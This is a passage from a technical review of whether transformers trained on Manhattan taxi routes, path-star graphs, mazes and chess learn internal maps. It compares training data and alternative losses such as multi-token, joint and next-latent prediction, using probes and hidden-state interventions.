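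To see what map the models' routes implied, the researchers had each model generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of junctions. A program then drew a street map from these rides, using real streets wherever it could. When a ride contained a turn that no street allowed, the program added a false street in that direction and chose the end point that made the longest stretch of the remaining ride legal. The map from the random-walk model's rides had streets with impossible orientations and streets that passed over others.

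A few isolated errors would not produce such a map. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took correct rides and changed a random direction in as many of them as the model had got wrong. The map the program drew from these rides was much closer to the real one. However, this control doesn't rule out a model that has a correct map but sometimes mistakes one junction for another. After that mistake, the model's remaining moves fit the wrong part of the city, and the program has to draw a false street to get there. The corrupted rides don't reproduce this effect, because the moves after the changed direction still fit the true route.

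The rides were also unusually demanding, because random pairs of junctions are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the random-walk training data. Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 rides of this kind with the random-walk model. It reached the goal in 81 per cent of them and made an illegal move in 8.5 per cent, so more than half of the failed rides stayed on real streets. If each ride had 90 moves, an error in one of every thousand moves would make about 8.5 per cent of the rides illegal.

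### Detours and compression

Vafa and colleagues next tested what happens if a taxi has to leave its planned route. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one. The table shows how many rides still reached the destination by legal moves, in per cent:

| Probability of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
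| Noisy shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A shortest route in the training data has about 38 moves on average, so in the 1 per cent column roughly a third of rides would contain at least one detour. About a third of the shortest-route model's rides failed, which suggests that a single detour usually makes it fail. The random-walk model performs well until most of its moves are detours.

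The compression test measures whether a model treats two different routes alike when they end at the same junction with the same destination still ahead, since the legal continuations are then identical. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked the probability of each token when the same continuations followed the other route. The model failed if any token had a probability below 0.01. The random-walk model passed for half of the junction–destination pairs, the shortest-route model for 10 per cent and the noisy-route model for 5 per cent.

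This test is severe because continuations to distant goals are about 80 tokens long, so one trial can check 2,400 tokens. If errors were independent, about three per 10,000 tokens would lower the score to one half. The score also depends on the threshold. At one in a million, the random-walk model scores 99 per cent, but it then accepts so many illegal moves that it fails a companion test.

That companion test, called distinction, checks whether the model tells different places apart. It looks for short continuations that are legal from one place but not from another, and measures how many of them the model accepts only where they are legal. The random-walk model found essentially all of them, and the shortest-route model found 20 per cent. But this comparison is biased against the shortest-route model. Suppose streets lead north and east from a junction, and the shortest route goes north.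 A model that predicts shortest routes perfectly gives east a probability of almost zero, and the test counts this as not knowing that east is legal, even if the model has a perfect map.

The detour and compression tests are fairer, since a model that has a map and can use it should find its way after a wrong turn. Based on these tests and the reconstructed map, Vafa and colleagues judged even the random-walk model to be far from recovering the street map. All of this evidence is behavioural, so we can't use it to tell a bad map from a good one that the model sometimes misuses.

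### A map, a position and a compass

For each junction v, Beckmann and colleagues first averaged the random-walk model's hidden states over many visits to v and subtracted the average over all junctions. They call the resulting direction, uᵥ, the junction's feature. To read the taxi's position, they then found the junction whose average was closest to the current hidden state. At layer 18, for 99.6 per cent of the junctions, this method was right in at least 90 per cent of visits.

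They also tested whether the model uses these features, by moving the taxi inside the network. Suppose the taxi is at junction X, one move from its destination, and that another junction, T, is also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The researchers changed the hidden state h at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

After the edit, the model chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used the features of random junctions instead.

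The hidden states also encode how the streets connect the junctions. For each compass direction, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which junction a move would lead to. At junctions held out of the probe's training, its predictions were correct for 89 per cent of legal moves.

The model carries its position forward instead of working it out from all the moves each time. On rides of about 30 moves, the researchers could read the current position 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 14.8 per cent after they removed the position information from the hidden states of all earlier moves. Keeping only the latest earlier position raised this to 60 per cent, and keeping the last six raised it to 92 per cent. Removing the recorded moves themselves made almost no difference. By the definitions used for the grid models, this is a map and not path-dependent computation. On rides of only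 two to four moves, the researchers could still read the position 69 per cent of the time without the earlier positions, so the model can also work out its position without them when there are few moves to add up.

The model chooses between legal streets using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Two dimensions of the hidden state encode the direction of the destination as an angle, with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the angle themselves, the taxi travelled in that direction. When they removed the two dimensions, the model's map still worked, with more than 99 per cent of moves remaining legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal at least 18 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

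The random-walk model can even take fairly direct routes. Its rides are normally 3.7 times as long as the shortest path, because it imitates the wandering in its training data. Subtracting a single direction from its hidden states reduced the ratio to 1.26, and 89 per cent of rides still ended at the goal.

### How one ride goes wrong

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns that the model makes, despite its good map, to superposition. More than 4,500 junctions share a hidden state of 1,600 dimensions, so their features can't all be perpendicular. In fact, 90 per cent of the features' variation lies in only 244 dimensions. On average, a junction's feature is only 48° from its nearest neighbour's.

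Situations in which a ride has lasted more than 60 moves and the goal is still at least 20 moves away make up only 0.1 per cent of the training data, but more than half of the illegal moves on the long test rides happen in them. In the example below, the taxi is at junction A in such a situation. The numbers are medians for one common type of failure, so they show the mechanism only roughly.

Because the situation is unfamiliar, the model represents its position weakly. A's feature has a strength of 244, about half the 509 that the researchers use when they repair a weak signal. Another junction in the city, B, has a feature whose cosine with A's is 0.38. This overlap alone gives B a strength of 0.38 × 244, or about 93, so noise from other activity in the hidden state has to add only about 151 for B to overtake A. If A's strength were 509, the noise would have to add about 316.

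This time the noise is large enough to make B the strongest feature. Suppose streets lead north and east from A, but east and south from B. The model now gives more probability to B's streets and outputs south, which is an invalid move because no street leads south from A. If the model then continues as if it were near B, the reconstruction program has to draw a false street from A towards B. This could explain how a model with an accurate map produced a drawing full of impossible streets.

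Most confusions do no such harm, because the model gives similar features to junctions that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. The city has 104 different sets of legal moves, and for 91 per cent of junctions, the feature is closer to the average feature for its own set than to the average for any other. In a typical slip, the wrong junction's feature has a cosine of 0.65 with the right one's, and both junctions allow exactly the same moves. The wrong junction needs less noise to replace the right one than B did, but the model's next move is still legal. The model can then use its record of recent positions to recover the correct position, and does so within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

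The Manhattan model groups junctions by their legal moves and still distinguishes nearly all of them, so a model can learn both the legal moves and the true state. In their later experiments on lines of places and Othello, Vafa and colleagues treated such grouping as a sign that a model had learned the moves instead of the state.

Interventions support this account of the errors. In failures like the one at A, removing the wrong junction's feature eliminated 55 per cent of the probability of illegal moves, and removing all the noise among the position features eliminated 80 per cent. About a quarter of illegal moves are of this type. In another quarter, the right junction's feature is still the strongest, but those of other junctions also influence the output. In 29 per cent, the position signal has almost disappeared. Most of the rest occur when a feature that promotes stopping becomes active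 late in the ride.

The same weakness affects the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and could read the correct shared junction after both routes in every pair. The failures occurred in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and increased the distance to the destination from a few moves to more than 60, the score fell from 98 to 17 per cent. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model assigns the two routes to different places.

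However, lost position may not explain all the failures. When the researchers added the correct junction's feature to the hidden state after every move, success with frequent detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 52 to 69 per cent. They made the edit at a single layer, so it may not have restored the position completely. The model may also not always use its map well on unfamiliar rides, even with the right position.

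### What the direct routes teach

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three models:

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions read correctly in at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Junctions where moving the encoded position worked in most trials | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Junctions with exactly the right set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
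| Compass error | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Long rides with no illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success with frequent detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The detours in the last row are harder than random ones. Three-quarters of the time, the test forces the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, as long as the goal can still be reached.

An angle chosen at random would be wrong by 90° on average, so all three models have learned something about direction. The two route-trained models, however, have a poor map. This fits their behaviour, since heading roughly the right way works along familiar routes but fails when something forces the taxi off them.

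The 12.7 per cent figure makes the shortest-route model's map look worse than it is, because it counts only junctions that the method reads correctly at least nine times out of ten. In a separate experiment, averaged over visits, the same method was right 54 per cent of the time and a linear probe 92 per cent. Vafa and colleagues also reported 91 per cent with a probe. The position is therefore present in most hidden states, but in a form that is harder to find by averaging. It also seems to matter less to the output. Moving the taxi with the probe's directions worked in only 20.5 per cent of trials, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages and 2.5 per cent with no edit.

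Direct routes might teach a model to rely less on position because the origin and destination determine the shortest route. The moves made so far add no information except how many there have been, so a model could work out the route at the start and count its way along it. On a random walk, the origin and destination give little information about where the taxi is after 30 moves, so the model has to keep track of the moves. The noisy routes allow some variation, but a taxi on them still never has to recover from a pointless turn.

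### Is the data the most important lever?

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the data matter more for these abilities than the architecture or the training objective. The three models also differ in size and amount of training, so this conclusion needs checking.

Size is the easier explanation to rule out. The noisy-route model has the same 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers as the random-walk model, but its map is about as poor as that of the small shortest-route model. Teoh and colleagues trained a random-walk model with 88 million weights, about as many as the shortest-route model has. Beckmann and colleagues could read 99.7 per cent of its junctions, and it succeeded on 77.5 per cent of rides with frequent detours. It trained for six passes through the data instead of one, which may be why it did better than the large model. A version with an added loss term scored about the same on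 both measures.

The amount of data is harder to judge. The random walks contain 39 times as many tokens as the shortest routes and almost three times as many as the noisy ones. Beckmann and colleagues trained another small random-walk model and measured it at several stages, which makes a rough comparison possible. Each weight update used about 65,000 tokens, so we can calculate how much data the model had seen at each stage:

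| Model | Different tokens seen | Junctions read correctly | Success with frequent detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks, after 1,500 updates | 0.1 billion | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Shortest routes, fully trained | 0.12 billion | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Random walks, after 10,000 updates | 0.66 billion | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Noisy shortest routes, fully trained | 1.7 billion | 17.1% | 0.2% |

The amount of data can't explain the gap between noisy routes and random walks. After 10,000 updates, the random-walk model already had a far better map than the noisy-route model, though it had seen less than half as many different tokens and less than a tenth as many in total, counting repeated passes. But the amount of data could explain some of the gap between shortest routes and random walks (12.7 against 99.6 per cent). With a similar amount of data, the random-walk model's junctions were no easier to read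 than the shortest-route model's. This comparison is also uneven, because the shortest-route model had repeated its data until it overfitted, while the random-walk model had seen each token only once.

So the kind of route matters, at least between the noisy routes and the random walks. But several properties of random walks could explain the difference. The walks start at every junction equally often, whereas taxi customers prefer some parts of the city. They bring the taxi into situations that a direct route never reaches, such as being three streets past the goal. They also train the model to give some probability to every legal street, including the bad ones. Vafa favours this last explanation in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), pointing out that random Othello players make moves that champions never would.

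### Random data in planning and chess

Experiments outside Manhattan suggest that these properties have different effects. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion weights to solve planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. They compared training on equal numbers of optimal plans, random walks, and random walks that never return to an earlier state. They then checked, at a randomly chosen step, whether the model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. It did so about 81 per cent of the time after training on random walks, 29 per cent after walks without repeats and 9 per cent after optimal plans.

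Yet linear probes could separate legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in all three cases. The models trained on optimal plans contained this information, but their probabilities did not reflect it, as we would expect if training rewarded them for predicting only the best action. The ranking of the models also changed on larger puzzles. With six blocks instead of the three to five used in training, the models trained on optimal plans solved 59 per cent of puzzles, those trained on non-repeating walks solved 53 per cent, and those trained on ordinary random walks solved none. The random plans had at most five steps, so the larger puzzles may have required longer plans than these models had seen. Still, the result shows that training can teach a model which moves are legal without teaching it to reach distant goals.

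Chess is a partial counterexample to the idea that random data teach the rules best. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained models with 86 million weights on random games and on games by people or chess programs. Each model then played an opponent that made random legal moves, until the model made an illegal move or the game ended. When trained on 500,000 games, the model trained on random games made an illegal move in 95 per cent of games, and the one trained on high-quality games did so in 82 per cent. The rate was 67 per cent after training on 10 million random games and 11 per cent after training on 16 million human games.

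The last model was less reliable than that suggests. When its games began with 60 random moves, it made an illegal move in 50 per cent of them. It had mostly learned to handle the positions that arise in human games. That was still no worse than the result for 10 million random games, although starting after 60 moves also left fewer moves in which to fail. The number of states may partly explain the difference from Manhattan. Random walks can revisit its 4,580 junctions many times, while random chess games reach only a tiny share of all positions and seldom repeat them.

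### Separating coverage from the amount of data

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) comes closest to a design that could settle the question. It trained models to predict the results of a robot's actions in two tasks. The two training sets for each task shared the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each added another 1,000 attempts by the robot. In one set, these attempts came from an early version of the robot's control program, which tried a wider range of actions, and in the other they came from the final version. The wider range gave better predictions on both tasks. However, these models learned to predict the next state directly, so the result may not carry over to transformers that see only a list of turns.

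For Manhattan, a fair test would use the same architecture, pairs of places and number of tokens throughout. This would mean cutting the random-walk data to match the shortest-route data, because even one shortest route for each of the 21 million pairs would total only about 0.9 billion tokens. Training the small model on 120 million tokens of random walks until it overfitted would show how much of the shortest-route model's poor map comes from having little data.

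Another data set could separate the effect of wide coverage from that of random targets. Each ride would begin with some random moves and then take the shortest route from wherever the taxi ended up. A loss mask would exclude the random moves, so the model's input would include unusual situations but it would be trained to predict only direct routes. If it developed a good map and could handle detours, coverage would be the important property, and goal-directed training would be compatible with a map. If the map appeared only when the random moves also counted towards the loss, the model would need to be trained to predict every legal street.

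## What changes when the loss is changed and the data are kept?

The Manhattan comparison changed the routes under a fixed loss. Other experiments keep the data and change the loss. Next-token prediction only requires the final hidden state to contain what matters for the next token, while several newer losses require more. These losses help a lot on path-star and mazes, but much less in Manhattan, where random walks already produce a good map.

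### Predicting several tokens from one state

The simplest alternative is *multi-token prediction*, in which extra output layers predict K further tokens from the same hidden state hₜ. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, gives the standard form:

L = − Σₜ [ log P(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + (λ/K) Σₖ log Pₖ(xₜ₊₁₊ₖ | hₜ) ]

Here k runs from 1 to K, and λ sets the weight of the extra predictions. Many large language models now train this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, partly because the extra predictions also speed up text generation.

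The weakness of this loss is that it scores each future token separately. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) gives an example with sequences of seven bits. The first four are random. The last three repeat the first three if the fourth bit is 1, and flip them if it is 0. After 101, the sequence continues with either 1101 or 0010, so each of the four remaining bits, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss on them from a hidden state that contains no information about the first three bits.

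Ahn and colleagues close this gap with *joint prediction*:

L = − Σₜ [ log P(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + (λ/d) Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊₁₊ᵢ | hₜ, xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ᵢ) ]

Now i runs from 1 to d, and each extra prediction also receives the correct tokens in between. A small attention module makes these predictions from only hₜ and those tokens. In the example, the module is given the fourth bit, 1, and has to predict the fifth. It can do so only if hₜ contains the first bit. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction also supplies the tokens in between, but its extra layers can attend to the whole history, so hₜ doesn't have to contain the first bit.

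Joint prediction still covers only the next d + 1 tokens. Teoh and colleagues prove that it produces a belief state if the probabilities of those tokens determine the probabilities of all later tokens. Walks on a grid with fresh names don't meet this condition. With d = 8, the loss covers about four steps, so the hidden state can drop the name of any place the walk can't reach in that many steps.

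### Predicting from both directions

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues looks all the way to the end of the sequence. One network, F, reads the beginning, and a second, B, reads the end backwards. Together they predict the two tokens at the edges of the gap between them:

L = − log P(xₜ₊₁ | F(x₁…xₜ), B(xₜ₊ₖ…x_T)) − log P(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | F(x₁…xₜ), B(xₜ₊ₖ…x_T))

Training averages this over many choices of t and k, including an empty ending. In the language that contains only ACA and BCB, F must then predict the last letter from the first, so it can't give the letters A and B the same vector. The general proof works the same way. A perfect model can generate the last token from F alone, then the one before it from F and the last token, and so on back to xₜ₊₁. Only F has read the past, so F must be a belief state. After training, the model generates text left to right with an empty ending,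 so it no longer needs to run B.

*MLM-U*, a form of masked prediction, uses both directions without requiring a belief state. It hides a random set of tokens M and trains the model to predict them from the visible ones:

L = − E[ log P(x_M | visible tokens) ]

The share of hidden tokens is also random, from none to all. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) derives a weighted version of this loss by averaging ordinary prediction over every order in which a model could fill in the sequence. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share, often 15 per cent, so they are never trained to produce a long answer from little context.

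The MLM-U model can read the visible tokens directly, so no single hidden state has to summarise them. The loss changes the difficulty of the predictions. In the path-star route 7 → 31 → 4 → 88 → 52, for example, if 31 is hidden and 4 is visible, the model can find 31 with one look-up back from 4. It needs two look-ups if only 88 and 52 are visible, and three if only the goal, 52, is visible. Random masking therefore creates, from unchanged data, the easier versions of the first choice that Frydenlund had to add to the data.

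### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues train the transformer together with a small side network, f, that predicts the transformer's next final-layer hidden state from the current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

To look further ahead, f applies itself to its own output. The loss for this *next-latent prediction* has three terms:

- **Token loss:** the usual −log P(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ).
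- **State loss:** the distance between the predicted state ĥₜ₊ᵢ and the real one hₜ₊ᵢ, averaged over i = 1 to d.
- **Agreement loss:** the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P(· | hₜ₊ᵢ) ‖ P(· | ĥₜ₊ᵢ)), which measures how far the token probabilities from the predicted state differ from those of the real one.

The total loss is L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_agreement. The state loss treats the real hidden state as a fixed target. Otherwise, training could lower this loss by making all hidden states alike, which would make them easy to predict but useless.

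Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so that hₜ gives the correct probabilities for the next token and f gives exactly the next hidden state. Starting from hₜ alone, we can draw xₜ₊₁, use f to compute hₜ₊₁, draw xₜ₊₂, and continue to the end of the sequence. This generates the whole future with the correct probabilities without rereading the past, so hₜ is a belief state. The argument requires only one-step predictions and doesn't use the agreement loss. Training the model to predict further ahead isn't necessary for this result, but it gives the model more to learn from.

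The proof shows that hₜ contains enough information but does not rule out extra information, so whether the hidden states are also compact is an empirical question.

### Path-star and mazes

On path-star graphs with two arms, Kitouni and colleagues report chance accuracy (50 per cent) for next-token prediction and 100 per cent for MLM-U. Adding reversed copies of the sequences to the next-token training data didn't help.

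The Belief State Transformer solved graphs with five arms of four nodes and graphs with two arms of 19 nodes. When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward network or the backward prediction, accuracy fell to chance. They also trained probes to predict the future route from the model's state. The probes recovered the nodes near the goal early in training and those near the centre later, as we would expect if the model was learning to work backwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar backward mechanism in models trained with multi-token prediction and argues that next-token training can't produce it. That can't be true in general, because Brinkmann and colleagues found backward chaining in a model trained by next-token prediction on trees.

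Ahn and colleagues tested joint prediction with a six-layer model. Joint prediction solved graphs with two arms of four nodes, two arms of nine nodes and five arms of four nodes, whereas separate multi-token prediction solved only the first of these. With seven arms of six nodes, joint prediction had not reached 100 per cent after 20,000 updates.

However, the experiments on joint prediction and the Belief State Transformer used only 50 node names and generated new graphs throughout training. Teoh and colleagues returned to the original conditions, with 100 names and a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Next-latent prediction stayed close to 100 per cent on all three shapes tested, including seven arms of six nodes. The Belief State Transformer solved the other two shapes but began to fail on the seven-arm shape, and the other losses did worse than in the easier set-up. Frydenlund's results also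 changed with these conditions, so path-star scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many node names were used and whether the training graphs were fixed.

Teoh and colleagues attribute their success to predicting states instead of tokens, but their state loss also covers the prompt, which the token losses exclude. The model is therefore trained to build up a summary of the graph as it reads the edges, before the route begins. Applying the state loss only to the route would show how much covering the prompt contributes.

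For mazes, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, compared MLM-U with next-token prediction in models of 8 million weights. Each model trained on 100,000 mazes, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 new ones of the same size. An answer counted only if the whole route was right:

| Maze size | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
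| Next-token prediction | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| MLM-U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

MLM-U also used a different architecture, an encoder–decoder, in which one part of the network processes the input and another produces the output. Nolte and colleagues used only a decoder for next-token prediction because that objective did worse with the encoder–decoder. The difference in architecture therefore can't explain the gap by itself, although the encoder–decoder may help MLM-U in particular.

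The amount of data also matters. Both losses used the same 100,000 mazes, and training went through them up to 3,000 times. Next-token prediction trains the model on the same predictions in each pass, while MLM-U hides different tokens each time and so trains it on a far more varied set.

### Four losses on the same Manhattan walks

Teoh and colleagues trained four models on the random walks through Manhattan. All four used the same 48-layer transformer, apart from the extra prediction modules. Where the loss allowed it, they set the prediction horizon to eight tokens beyond the next one. They left out the Belief State Transformer because training it would have taken too much compute.

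| | Next-token | Multi-token | Joint | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank of hidden states | 160.1 | 57.7 | 215.8 | 52.7 |
| Valid routes with random detours at 75% of steps | 85% | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states use. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of a matrix of hidden states divided by the sum of all its singular values. It ranges from 1, when every state lies along one direction, to 384, the width of this model, when the states spread evenly over all directions.

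Next-latent prediction has the best or joint best score in every row, and it reduces the share of invalid routes from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. But multi-token prediction, which has no guarantee of a belief state, matches next-latent prediction on detours and nearly matches it on effective rank. Joint prediction has a guarantee under certain conditions, yet its compression score is only half that of ordinary training. The theory therefore doesn't predict the ranking well. Multi-token prediction also cut the rank by almost two-thirds without improving compression, so a low rank doesn't mean that a model treats two routes to the same junction alike.

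*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that the gradients of multi-token prediction encourage belief states without guaranteeing them, and offers this as a possible reason for the method's good results. The paper also reports that an extended version of the loss improved legality, compression and robustness in Manhattan.

The detour scores are all whole percentages, so the test may have used as few as 100 rides. In that case, chance alone could move each score by several points.

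### A better map or a more readable one?

Beckmann and colleagues later examined the next-token and next-latent models from this experiment. The two transformers are the same size and were trained on the same data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss better than comparing kinds of route does.

| | Next-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions read correctly in at least 90% of visits | 99.7% | 99.9% |
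| Streets recovered by a probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Junctions with exactly the right set of legal moves | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Long rides with no illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success with frequent detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression score | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The map improved a good deal on the street probe, with the share of missing streets falling from 18.1 to 5.2 per cent. But behaviour barely changed, with a difference of one point on the detour test. That difference is within chance if the test used 1,000 rides, as another of their detour experiments did.

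One reason to doubt the improvement in the map is that the street probe and the loss involve nearly the same task. The probe predicts the junction that a move leads to, while the side network f trains the transformer to make its next hidden state predictable from the current one and the move. We should therefore expect streets to become easier for the probe to read, whether or not the transformer uses them more.

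A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers inserted a junction's feature into the network, supplied a move, and checked whether the feature of the correct next junction was among the five that grew most. It was for 39.7 per cent of streets in the next-token model but only 17.5 per cent in the next-latent model. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more, for two good reasons. In a separate training run, the score on the insertion test fell from 59.3 to 32.2 per cent while the model's other abilities improved. The test also gives the model only one earlier position to read, whereas it normally reads several. They also argue that the next-latent model's low score counts against the test, because training with its loss should have made it learn the streets. This argument is circular, because the test was meant to find out whether the model had learned them.

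Their measurements of lost positions help explain why behaviour changed so little. On long rides, the strongest feature was for the wrong junction at 0.56 per cent of steps in the next-token model and 0.24 per cent in the next-latent model. But the next-token model found the right junction again within five moves 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for the next-latent model. Multiplying each model's error rate by the share of errors it did not correct within five moves gives a rough rate of 5 lasting errors per 10,000 steps for both.

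The architecture suggests another explanation. The state loss acts on the output of the last layer, which later tokens cannot read because no layer follows it. A belief state there, even a perfect one, can help predict the next token but cannot help compute the next position. The loss can improve navigation only indirectly, by changing earlier layers.

An experiment by Teoh and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a two-layer transformer to track the order of five objects through sequences of 12 shuffles. The transformer failed on sequences of 36, with or without next-latent prediction during training. The side network was more than 95 per cent accurate on these longer sequences when it was given only the first hidden state and updated it without the transformer. It had learned a general rule for updating the state, but the transformer didn't use that rule when it ran by itself.

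The two detour tests also gave different results for the same two models. Teoh and colleagues, who chose detours at random and used places at most 50 moves apart, found a gain of ten points. Beckmann and colleagues found a gain of one point in a harder test. They chose detours against each model's own predictions, which often pushed rides into situations that training almost never covers. A better loss may help with random detours, while these harder situations may require different data.

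### What the extra losses cost

Most of these losses make next-token prediction slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, measures how uncertain a model is. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With d = 2, the results were:

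| | Next-token | Multi-token | Joint | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 11.18 | 10.88 |
| Average accuracy on eight language tests | 58.82% | 58.69% | 58.63% | 59.21% |
| Training steps per second | 3.09 | 2.58 | 2.92 | 2.79 |

Next-latent prediction raised average accuracy by 0.39 points, but with d = 1 it scored 58.79 per cent, slightly below ordinary training. Even with d = 2, it did better on some tests and worse on others, gaining 1.6 points on a set of easy science questions and losing 1.3 on one about resolving pronouns.

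On simple children's stories, the original Belief State Transformer trained at about a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary transformer and had a next-token loss of 1.013, compared with 0.929. Hu and colleagues later gave most of the weight in the loss to ordinary next-token prediction, used only 2 per cent of the possible pairs of beginnings and endings, and shared one set of parameters between the two networks. These changes brought the next-token loss down to 0.926, but training was still almost four times slower than for an ordinary transformer.

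In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh traces part of the cost of multi-token prediction to its gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. Let p be the model's early prediction of a token, q its own next-token prediction of the same token a few steps later, and x the token that actually appears. The gradient at the hidden state that makes the early prediction is

Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x)

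where W is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for tokens. The first part moves the early prediction towards what the model will predict later, when it has seen more. The second part depends on the token that happened to appear, so it contains a lot of chance. It makes up about 80 per cent of the gradient that reaches the shared layers and has roughly a quarter of the first part's signal-to-noise ratio.

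Teoh kept the second part only in the updates to W. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, this lowered perplexity from 10.89 to 10.74, closing about half of the gap to ordinary training, which reached 10.57. Average accuracy was 57.31 per cent, compared with 56.80 for standard multi-token prediction and 56.75 for next-token prediction.

### Can a loss make up for narrow data?

In the Manhattan experiments, changing the loss mattered much less than changing the data. Training on random walks produced a far better map than training on either kind of direct route. Adding next-latent prediction to the random-walk training raised the share of reliably readable junctions only from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent. That model had almost no room to improve, so a new loss might do more for one trained on shortest routes, but Teoh and colleagues used only random walks.

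The theory doesn't guarantee that next-latent prediction would produce a map when trained on shortest routes. A belief state only has to predict the futures that occur in the training data. On shortest routes, a hidden state that contains the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far is already a belief state, without a separate record of the taxi's position. Next-latent prediction might still favour a map, because its small side network would have difficulty computing each turn from the origin and destination alone. But a model could satisfy both conditions of the proof perfectly on shortest routes and still fail to represent the taxi's position after a wrong turn.

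## Does training by reward teach more than copying routes?

In almost all the experiments so far, models learned from routes that researchers supplied. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own routes and receives a reward if they reach the goal. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with supervised training (next-token prediction on given routes). The reward-trained models did better on new pairs of places. But the paper's proofs suggest that, for the most common method, the improvement comes from the new routes the model generates, not from a better loss.

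### Two tables in the weights

The task uses a single random graph of 100 nodes, where each possible connection exists with a probability of 15 per cent. Each training sequence names a source and a target and then lists a path between them:

source, target, source, a, b, …, target, end

The researchers trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on about a fifth of the source–target pairs that have a route, with ten random paths for each, and tested it on the rest. Because the graph never changes, the model can store it in its weights. The model also doesn't need to compute its position in the graph, because the current node is always the last token of the path so far.

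A correct next node must have a connection from the current node and must be able to reach the target. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, an earlier analysis of the same task, proved that a one-layer transformer can store both facts for every pair of nodes. In a simplified transformer, the score of a next node k is

z(k) = M[current, k] + V[target, k]

where M should contain the connections and V should record which nodes can reach which targets.

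### What supervised training copies

Suppose that the model's output depends only on the target t and the current node c, and let N(t, c, k) be the number of times that k comes next for that pair in the training paths. Wang and colleagues prove that the lowest supervised loss then requires

P(k | t, c) = N(t, c, k) / Σⱼ N(t, c, j)

If a pair never occurs in training, any output for it gives the same loss.

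For example, suppose the training paths to node 9 pass through node 4 ten times, and continue to node 5 six times, to 7 three times and to 8 once. The best model gives these nodes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose other training paths go from 4 through 6 to 2, and from 2 to 9, so 6 is also a correct choice. No training path to 9 goes through 6, so the best model still gives it a probability of zero. Giving it 0.1 and reducing the others in proportion would raise the loss by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits per prediction. The loss therefore penalises the model for using *transitivity*, the rule that if 4 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 9, then 4 leads to 9.

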